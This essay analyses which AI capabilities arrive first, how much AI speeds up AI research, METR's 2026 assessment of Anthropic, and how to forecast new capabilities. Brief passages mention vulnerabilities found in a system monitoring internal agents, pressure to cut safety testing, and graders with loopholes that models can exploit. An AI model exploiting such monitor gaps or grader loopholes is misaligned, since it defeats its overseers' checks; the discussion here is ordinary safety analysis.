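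However, a developer can have other reasons to teach a model to make slides. It can earn money from the skill now, and it may not know when automated research will arrive. Patel himself accepted that teaching common tools such as browsers once, in training, is more efficient than teaching them separately for every customer. One reader replied that automated researchers don't need to learn like people to be useful, because they only have to speed up the usual research process.

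Patel's observation is better evidence about how well skills transfer than about which skills developers prioritize. If models have to learn skills one at a time, the order in which developers train them matters more. Poor generalization therefore makes a rapid path to human-like AI less likely, but it supports the claim that the choice of training environments determines which capabilities arrive first.

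He also described a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that jobs consist of hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training process for each would cost more than it saved.

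The time needed to build an environment is a smaller obstacle for AI research. Suppose an environment takes an engineer 40 hours to build and the resulting skill saves each user an hour a week. A single biologist would take 40 weeks to recover that time, while 500 researchers at an AI company would recover it in less than half a working day. This faster return, together with the in-house experts and code, is probably the best reason to expect AI research skill to arrive before skill at equally difficult jobs.

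### Research taste

Even Paleka says nobody really knows how to train models to have taste, or research judgment, which researchers need. Developers could use reinforcement learning on the whole path from an idea to its result, but the result may come long after the idea, and there are few results to learn from. A company that learned the outcomes of 40 substantial research ideas a year would need more than 25 years to collect 1,024 scores, the number NVIDIA used for a single update in its software training.

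Paleka answers that developers don't have to solve this first. They can train models for the surrounding tasks and let people supply the taste, which shortens the time between an idea and its result. Better tools would then help researchers find out how to automate the rest. He therefore expects AI research to be automated gradually, and teachers and novelists to see a more sudden change later, when developers turn to their work. He predicts that for a year or two, public models will be much worse at tasks unrelated to AI research than they could be with a little training.

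Greenblatt is more optimistic about taste itself. He said in August that models' taste was improving and already "not complete garbage". The tests of late 2026 partly support both views, since models could suggest promising studies but not design useful evaluations. If deciding what to study is the last part of the job that models learn, a company's strong wish to automate it has so far made little difference.

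### Three explanations for an early lead

Research engineering skill might arrive early because developers want it most, because computers can check the work, or because models train on so much code in pretraining. Reed describes the last of these reasons. The code in the training data is the work itself, but for most other jobs the data contains descriptions and advice, with no record of anyone doing the work.

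The three causes can combine. As a rough approximation, a skill's improvement is the amount of practice multiplied by how much the model learns from each unit of practice. Suppose AI research gets 40 units of practice and mathematics gets 10, but exact checking lets the model learn five times as much from each unit of mathematics practice. Research would then improve by 40 and mathematics by 50, even though the developer put four times as much effort into research.

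Which skills developers choose to train may depend on what is easy to check. *State of play of AI progress*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, describes researchers noticing that current techniques can raise the score on a new evaluation and then committing fully to it. In that case, developers choose the skill because it is trainable. A company that cared only about prestige or sales might make the same choice.

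To separate the explanations, we need cases in which they lead to different expectations.

| Case | If developers' wish to automate research decides | If easy checking decides | If pretraining data decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing CUDA kernels, which are rare in public code | Early | Early | Later than common programming | Large gains from training |
| Proving theorems, compared with AI research | AI research leads | Proofs lead | No clear order, since models read much of both | Proofs lead on the hardest problems |
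| Finding a proof, compared with explaining it | No clear order | Finding leads | No clear order, since papers do both | Finding leads |
| Choosing research directions | Early | Late | Late | Late so far |
| Playing the card game Dominion | Late | Early, if anyone trains for it | Good advice, weak play | Claude plays it poorly, according to Reed |

Ease of checking could explain most of these cases, but the last one, Dominion, shows why it can't be the whole explanation. A computer can score a card game perfectly, but a model may still play it badly if nobody has chosen to train it on that game. We don't know whether Anthropic has ever trained Claude on Dominion, so this case is more an illustration than a test.

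The kernel results are evidence that pretraining data isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. A model that has read millions of programs in other languages starts with much of what it needs, and training from a weak starting point often failed.

### Acceleration in coding and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the speed of progress on four measures: Epoch's Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results. They then repeated this with more data.

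Progress accelerated on three of the measures. For these, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. (Time horizons are on a log scale, so a straight line for them means steady exponential growth.) Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much it sped up.

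Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that developers have deliberately targeted both fields and that computers can easily check answers in both, so either cause could explain the acceleration. The study also has no measure of work that is hard to check, so it can't show whether progress on such work accelerated too.

One small clue is that the acceleration began in 2024 with reasoning models such as o1, about a year before OpenAI announced its deadlines for an AI researcher. OpenAI may have had that goal privately for much longer, but the training method used checkable answers from the start.

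WeirdML, the measure closest to AI research, is the exception. A single straight line fit its results best. If developers' interest in AI research had raised every skill connected with machine learning, WeirdML scores should have accelerated too. Epoch AI suggests the test's rules explain the lack of acceleration. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use any tools, whereas developers usually train agents that can run programs and try again.

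If so, models improved more at the way of working they had practised than at machine learning as a subject. That fits the fourth premise well but makes "AI research skill" look less like one ability. The result is also uncertain because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change with confidence.

### The mathematical results of 2026

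Mathematics offers a better comparison than coding or machine learning. Computers can check a formal proof exactly, but proving theorems is not AI research and has far fewer paying customers than programming. In 2026, AI systems' ability in mathematics moved ahead of their ability in AI research on the hardest problems. It should have lagged behind if developers' wish to automate their own work decided which abilities arrive first.

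- In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as the first somewhat famous problem to fall to a language model.
- In September, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, it proved that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time.
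- On October 6, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.
- On October 26, it announced three more, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers (OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also covers the Kakeya conjecture and quantum field theory).
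- On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Williams thinks the proof probably contains more Lean than people have ever written, so the model can't have learned to produce it just by reading a lot of Lean. It could still draw on the ordinary code and mathematics it had read.

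These successes surprised many of the people closest to the work. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic employee had challenged Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) that it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On August 28, OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

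Developers clearly chose mathematics as a training subject. The results could still be a surprise, because a company can train hard for a skill and underestimate how well the training will work. Developers may also have expected mathematics to improve reasoning in general, and so to help with AI research. The results are therefore evidence against AI research skill having a special lead over other abilities, but not against the importance of what developers choose to train.

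### How exact checking helps

Succeeding once at a proof and succeeding once at an office task are not equally hard. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, the same month the company published hundreds of new theorems. The published theorems include only problems that models solved, whereas the research task results also count failures. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was part of an effort in which its agents tried every open problem on the prize list and a few others.

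Exact checking makes rare successes useful. Suppose a model solves a math problem correctly in 1% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which an exact checker will identify. Now suppose the model writes research plans, 1% of which are good, and a judge accepts 95% of good plans but also 5% of bad ones. If one plan in 100 is good, the judge will accept about six on average, and only about one of those will be good. The model is equally capable in both cases but far more useful to a user in mathematics.

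So mathematics may lead partly because of how people use finished models, not only because of what the models practised. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, so this can't be the main explanation for them. OpenAI published how many problems it had attempted, which helps to show how selective the list is.

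In at least one case, AI agents also evidently found a correct argument before they had a complete formal version of it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI wrote that its agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. Practice on checkable problems may have taught the agents to judge their own steps, which would be a form of transfer from scored work to unscored work. OpenAI hasn't described the training in enough detail to confirm this.

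A comparison within mathematics is cleaner because the field, the models and the companies stay the same. A proof is easier to check than an explanation of it. Alpöge released the Lean version of his proof because the written draft was 250,000 pages of what he called "slop" (Cutts, 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Mathematicians also told NPR that the Navier–Stokes solution hadn't taught them much (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*).

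This is the best evidence from mathematics that checking matters more than developers' wishes, since both companies would surely have liked a readable proof. It isn't conclusive, though. People may need years to absorb a hard proof whoever wrote it, and the companies may have asked their models for a correct argument first and a clear one later. If models soon learn to write good explanations after some targeted training, the lag will look like a result of developers' priorities.

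New theories are even harder to check. Patel said in August that models had settled specific conjectures but had produced nothing comparable to the founding of group theory, the study of symmetry. Greenblatt thought they had made a modest start, with new constructions and unexpected connections, and saw no sharp line between those and a major theory. The same division exists in AI research, where a model can speed up a kernel long before it produces an idea as useful as scaling laws.

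A developer could test more directly how much its own training choices affect which skills arrive first. It could pick two skills that its model hasn't practised and whose results are equally easy to check, one useful for AI research, such as tuning an optimizer, and one not, such as planning delivery routes. It would then train the model on both, using the same number of tasks and the same computing power for each. If the model improved about equally at both, any lead that AI research has in practice would have to come from the larger share of training it normally gets. If the model improved much faster at tuning optimizers, the cause would be something about the work or the pretraining data.

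## How much research skill speeds up AI progress

A model that does some research tasks ten times as fast as a person speeds up AI progress by much less than ten times. People still do the rest of the work, experiments still need chips, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The best outside estimate comes from METR, which judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

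### Why the whole speeds up less than the parts

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and models can speed up the tasks that fill 80 of them. If the models make those tasks ten times as fast, the 80 days shrink to eight. The other 20 days stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if models speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, then

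overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If a model speeds up 80 days of work in a 100-day project, the overall speedup can't exceed 5x, because the other 20 days remain even if the model does its share instantly. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the work that models speed up | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
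|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |

Once models are fast at a task, making them even faster at it adds little to the overall speed of research. If models do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 3.6x. Raising their speed on that work to 100 times lifts the overall speedup to 4.8x, while extending the tenfold speed to 95% of the work lifts it to 6.9x. A developer whose models already write good code would therefore gain more from environments that teach them to interpret experiments than from more coding practice, provided it could build a reliable grader for those environments.

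The formula also helps explain why estimates of overall acceleration were low in early 2026, even though AI was already helping engineers a lot. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x a few months later. If engineering made up half of research, a 1.6x speedup there would speed up research overall by a factor of only 1.23.

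### Changes in the work and the supply of chips

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A reader of Kwa's note on these figures pointed out that code output could at most double if research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions and coding initially took half the time. The eightfold rise means that people were writing much more code for each hour of other work.

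Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much coding agents had increased research output. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he found that every standard economic model he tried implied that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. In one simple model, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

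The assumption about the value of the code is the doubtful one. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. Speed figures can be too high because people take on tasks that AI does quickly but weren't worth doing before. If a programmer builds three internal dashboards in a day but two go unused, her code output has risen much more than her useful output.

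Extra work can also be valuable. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff skipped some experiments when coding an idea took a day or two, but that they try far more of them with AI. A formula based on the old list of tasks omits these experiments.

Experiments need chips, though, and AI research skill doesn't directly produce any. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and agents now prepare 500. The team can still run only 100, but it can pick the most promising and check them for bugs first. If bugs used to ruin 30 of every 100 runs and agents catch nearly all of them, the team gets almost 100 useful results instead of 70, a gain of about 1.4x with the same chips.

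On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why, if clever research matters so much, the many people who tried to build reasoning models in 2022 had to wait for more computing power. Greenblatt answered that they would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs, and that plentiful compute had let researchers get results even when their settings or code weren't quite right. He thinks reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning could have given interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3, if done well and on a large scale. On this account, skilled labour can replace some compute, but how much is an open question.

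### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

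The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models Anthropic never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that the result depends heavily on these internal models, because the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed.

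| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of index scores | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave results as low as 1.1x, and most fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence other than benchmarks.

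METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', or its earlier progress may have been faster than the index shows. If the true rate before October 2025 was a third higher than recorded, an apparent acceleration of 1.9x would really be about 1.4x.

The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, mostly ones that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can build training environments most easily for such tasks, so the index could accelerate more than the models' usefulness in open-ended work. METR accepts that its figure might apply only to well-specified tasks. The acceleration would still be real, since much of AI research consists of them.

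### AI's share of the acceleration

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate is that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was running at twice its earlier rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

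AI was mostly helping people do research, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says this finding applies to the next year. The finding is compatible with Amdahl's law, because a 2x acceleration may still be well below the limit the law sets.

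Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said the material could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

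Outsiders can examine evidence that progress sped up, because METR published the index results and Epoch AI had already found acceleration on three of its four public measures. But METR's reasons for crediting most of the speedup to AI are largely redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that.

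Some well-informed people had expected an acceleration of less than 2x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything at four times the speed.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

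In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than 2x. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. Compute is still growing at about its old rate, so algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If the two used to contribute one unit of progress each per year, doubling the total to four units requires three from algorithms. Cotra puts the necessary speedup in algorithms at roughly 2.5x to 3x, and widens this to 2x to 3x because METR's estimate is uncertain.
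2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by compute. With compute on its old path, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up a faster pace takes more and more labour. After several months at that pace, Cotra thinks the necessary speedup may be about 10x.

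She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. The gain is much bigger than from hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Respondents to such polls may be thinking mostly of the tasks they now give to AI.

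Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt the 10x figure. Making a researcher's work ten times faster overall requires AI to speed up at least 90% of it, and at exactly 90% the AI would have to do its share instantly. People at leading companies still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and agents at OpenAI failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given in October. Anthropic's internal models may be better than that, but it would be surprising if less than 10% of the work still ran at human speed.

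The second step may be the one to revise. If the formula weighted labour at 70% and experiment compute at 30%, a 2x to 3x overall speedup would require a labour speedup of only 2.7x to 4.8x. Agents can also make experiments more productive by catching bugs before a run starts. Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain.

### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

In August, three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published its own report on the risks from automated research. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators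 in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the acceleration estimate was to two.

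Anthropic's February report argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) objected that research could accelerate a great deal before it was fully automated. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, mainly because of evidence that emerged later, but thought that a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", provided little evidence about the risk.

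As Cotra summarises the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. On METR's central figures, AI's contribution alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.8x, so whether the second condition holds depends partly on whether AI has to account for all of the doubling or just most of it. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

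In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

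A threshold that counts expected progress can give an earlier warning than one that counts only measured progress. To measure a change in the speed of progress, an evaluator needs several models from after the change, and by then the company has already used those models in its research.

### Safeguards and the length of a development cycle

Developers also spend time testing and securing models, and they sometimes stop work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training in July 2026. When it restricted work on its Astra models the next month, it moved most of the freed chips to training other models. But chips training other models aren't training the restricted ones, so restricting work on a company's strongest models can slow progress at the frontier even when few chips are idle.

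As research gets faster, a safeguard that takes a fixed amount of time lengthens the development cycle by a larger proportion. A month of safety testing adds about 11% to a cycle in which the research takes nine months. If AI cuts the research to one month, the testing doubles the length of the cycle, and a company that fears its competitors has more reason to shorten the testing.

The following made-up example shows how much a fixed delay matters if each generation of a model speeds up research on the next. The first generation takes 12 months to develop, and research speed doubles with each generation. AI speeds up all of the work in one case, but in the other, three months of each cycle go to a final training run and safety checks that AI can't shorten.

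| Generation | AI speeds up everything | Three months stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Third | 3 months | 5.3 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 4.1 months |
| Fifth | 0.75 months | 3.6 months |
| Total | 23 months | 32 months |

In the first case, any number of generations would fit into 24 months. This is absurd as a forecast, but it is the pattern people mean by runaway self-improvement. In the second case, the company can never release more than four generations a year. Both cases leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which could stop research speed from doubling each time.

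Models might speed up the safety checks as well, but so far METR's staff have judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. People may also need to spend more time watching the agents that do the research. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems. If a company has to add human review to make such monitoring reliable, a larger share of the work runs at human speed.

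A company can also choose to go slower. On September 12, while METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. METR's estimate covers the year up to October, so it can't show whether Anthropic acted on this.

### Five years of progress in one

METR measured a company in which people still directed the research. Greenblatt's forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast is for a later stage, when AI systems roughly match the best human experts at AI research. His median forecast is that they would then make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. He says five years is perhaps the distance from GPT-3 to Mythos 5.

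Much of that past progress came from larger training runs, which automated researchers couldn't simply repeat. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Greenblatt thinks Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. Spread evenly over six years, this is roughly a threefold increase per year. A developer that tried to fit five years of progress into one would get only one of the five increases, leaving it with about a hundredth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Its AI researchers would have to make five years' worth of ordinary algorithmic improvements, plus enough others to make up for the missing compute. Greenblatt accepts that they would have to overcome hugely diminishing returns.

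Even if they managed it, Patel thought an AI system that was superb at building AI might not be able to do every job it was given. The tests he proposed were improving manufacturing processes at the chipmaker TSMC and outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics.

Greenblatt argues for this step on the grounds that skills transfer between kinds of work. He expects automated researchers to be good scientists in general, extremely good at kernels and other work with quick feedback, and at least as good as people at the rest. He says models already look somewhat like this and don't come across as narrow savants. He thinks models have improved at nearly every type of intellectual work since GPT-4, so another five years' worth of progress should bring similarly broad improvement.

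However, in the years since GPT-4, developers also watched where their models failed users, bought data from experts and built environments for the failures they found. A company that compressed five years of algorithmic work into one would get only one year of contact with users and experts. If past improvements in legal work, for example, came mainly from what developers learned from lawyers rather than from better algorithms, Greenblatt's comparison overstates how far legal skill would advance.

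### Reed's argument that practice has to come from the world

Reed thinks contact with users is essential. He believes that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. He guesses that no AI company has records showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Even a method that needs only a hundredth of the usual data would not help where no relevant data exists.

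Programming is the field where models have had the most to learn from. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, an AI developer with today's talent and chips would need tens of billions of hours of human labour to teach a model to code. He thinks AI companies are in that position now for most kinds of work.

Reed objects to simulated practice for two reasons. First, a developer can't tell whether a model is improving at a skill without observing real success. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults. An automated researcher that trained its successor to win elections would have a much worse version of this problem, because its only evidence would be a score on a simulated election.

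Second, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers don't decide what they will pay for a new product, and rivals don't decide how to respond, until a company sells it. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

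The SWE-bench example is weaker support than it seems. More than half of the solutions that pass the tests would also satisfy the maintainers, so the tests are imperfect but still quite informative, and a developer can improve a grader by studying what the maintainers reject. The point about information that doesn't exist yet is stronger, but it applies mainly to work whose success depends on other people's choices. Designing a bridge or applying a tax rule depends much less on those choices.

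A model might also learn quickly once it starts a job, as people do. Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop this ability, because they would need a varied supply of real problems to compare learning methods. Patel suggested an environment that would at least get them started, in which a model must train another model to improve as it repeatedly plays the same video game, without being told how. A developer could also hold back all its tasks from one profession, then measure how fast models learn that work with each method. Good results would be evidence against Reed's view, although most jobs are messier than a game or a set of prepared tasks.

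### AI systems that build environments for other fields

Automated researchers could build training environments for law, finance or medicine, so they wouldn't have to rely on transfer alone. AI systems already do part of this work in machine learning and software. GPT-5 wrote 555 working machine-learning tasks without human supervision, and an agent at Reflection AI turned old software repairs into coding tasks.

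The bottleneck formula also applies to building environments. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to build one, with 30 spent on the software and 10 on learning from practitioners what counts as good work. If AI builds the software 100 times as fast, the total falls to 10.3 hours, a speedup of 3.9x. For tax returns, old returns with tax officials' corrections may already provide the information the builder needs from practitioners, and an AI system could turn thousands of them into tasks with little help. But a contract negotiation task needs a simulated opponent, and a model that learns to beat the simulation may only be learning its quirks.

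The automatic check in the GPT-5 project could miss a badly chosen metric, but a machine-learning researcher can spot one by reading the task. An AI system that builds environments for a trade it doesn't know can't spot such a mistake this way, and could produce a million tasks that all reward it.

Slow feedback also limits progress. If a marketing plan takes six months to show results, a thousand copies of a model can try a thousand plans at once, but the developer still gets only two rounds of real results a year, however fast its research is. Models could learn skills with quick, recorded results soon after AI research is automated, but skills with slow results would take longer unless they transfer from work the models have already practised.

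Reed thinks this gives whoever holds detailed records of real work more power than people realise. An insurer with decades of claims has practice material that AI research cannot invent. He also considers it plausible that AI companies will enter such businesses themselves, one industry at a time, to get the data.

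## Predicting capabilities from the environments being built

Outsiders can't see which tasks a developer trains its models on, but they can often estimate which abilities training will improve next. A forecaster can ask five questions about an ability, most of which can be at least partly answered before the next model comes out. The answers are more useful for predicting which ability will come next than when it will arrive, so they work best alongside past trends.

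### Five questions about an ability

| Question | How an outsider can find out | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are developers buying environments for this work, or hiring people to build them? | Job advertisements, acquisitions, bounties, interviews with suppliers | The most valuable environments may never reach the market, and a purchase may only mean that models are weak at the work |
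| 2. Does a reliable grader exist? | Try to write one, then give it bad work that looks good | Work that passes a test of one part may fail in a whole system |
| 3. How long and costly is one rollout? | Do the task once and add up the time and computing | A small, cheap version may teach the same skill |
| 4. Do current models succeed at least occasionally? | Run a public model 64 times and read the successes | Unreleased models may be better, and failures may come from the setup |
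| 5. How much transfer has similar training shown? | Look for experiments that kept the test tasks out of training | Most published experiments use small models and test tasks much like the training tasks |

This order saves effort, because reading job advertisements takes less work than running a model 64 times. If a task has no reliable grader, costs too much to run, or is one the model never solves, a developer can't easily train the ability directly. Models would then have to pick it up from pretraining or transfer, which is harder to predict.

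Greenblatt argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE means software engineering) that when a task is easy to check, a developer can train a model on it, and the finished model can test its own work and fix its mistakes. He thinks models are far better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks only their trainers can check. Forecasters should therefore ask whether a model will still have the grader after training. For example, a developer can train a model to predict the results of old experiments, but a researcher using it on a new experiment has no recorded result to check the prediction against.

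According to a commenter on that essay, another reason models succeed at very long software tasks is that these tasks are easy to split among many workers who each know little about the whole. If so, models could still be late to master a task with an excellent grader because the task can't be divided up.

Cost estimates vary widely. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1. A reader replied that 500,000 tokens at $15 per million would cost $7.50. If a developer uses a task five times with 64 rollouts each time, the cost per task is $32 to $320 by Greenblatt's guess and $2,400 by the reader's figure, which matches Mechanize's estimate. These figures are rough, so a forecaster should rule out direct training only when the cost is extreme, as it is for a full-scale training run.

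Testing whether a model can occasionally succeed at a task also takes care. Greenblatt found that simple setups weren't enough for very large tasks. With software he wrote to organise several agents, models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two programming projects. A forecaster therefore learns little about tasks of that size from seeing a model fail on one prompt.

### Forecasts for kernels, research directions and spreadsheets

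| | Writing kernels | Choosing research directions | Building a financial model in Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Anthropic advertises jobs building them | OpenAI recruits people to design evaluations of research judgment | Suppliers build them for developers |
| Grader | Good, with known loopholes | Only for choices whose results are already known | Good for the arithmetic, weak for the assumptions |
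| One rollout | Minutes to hours on a GPU | Hours to months | Probably minutes, with no experiments to run |
| Occasional success | Yes | At picking between given ideas, but METR's staff found no useful evaluation designs | Probably, and cheap to test |
| Transfer | Large gains on new problems, especially similar ones | Little evidence | Probably some from coding, since formulas are a kind of code |

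All five questions have good answers for kernel writing. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists Anthropic's results on a related task, speeding up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

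A reasonable estimate is a 75% chance that, by June 30, 2027, a public model will produce verified speedups on at least 35 of the 56 KernelBench problems that Agarwal and colleagues used, under the same checks. The best model sped up 22 in September 2026. The target is well below 56 because some of PyTorch's own kernels may already run close to the chip's limit. Because the problems are public, an evaluator should also test new operations in case the model has only memorised solutions.

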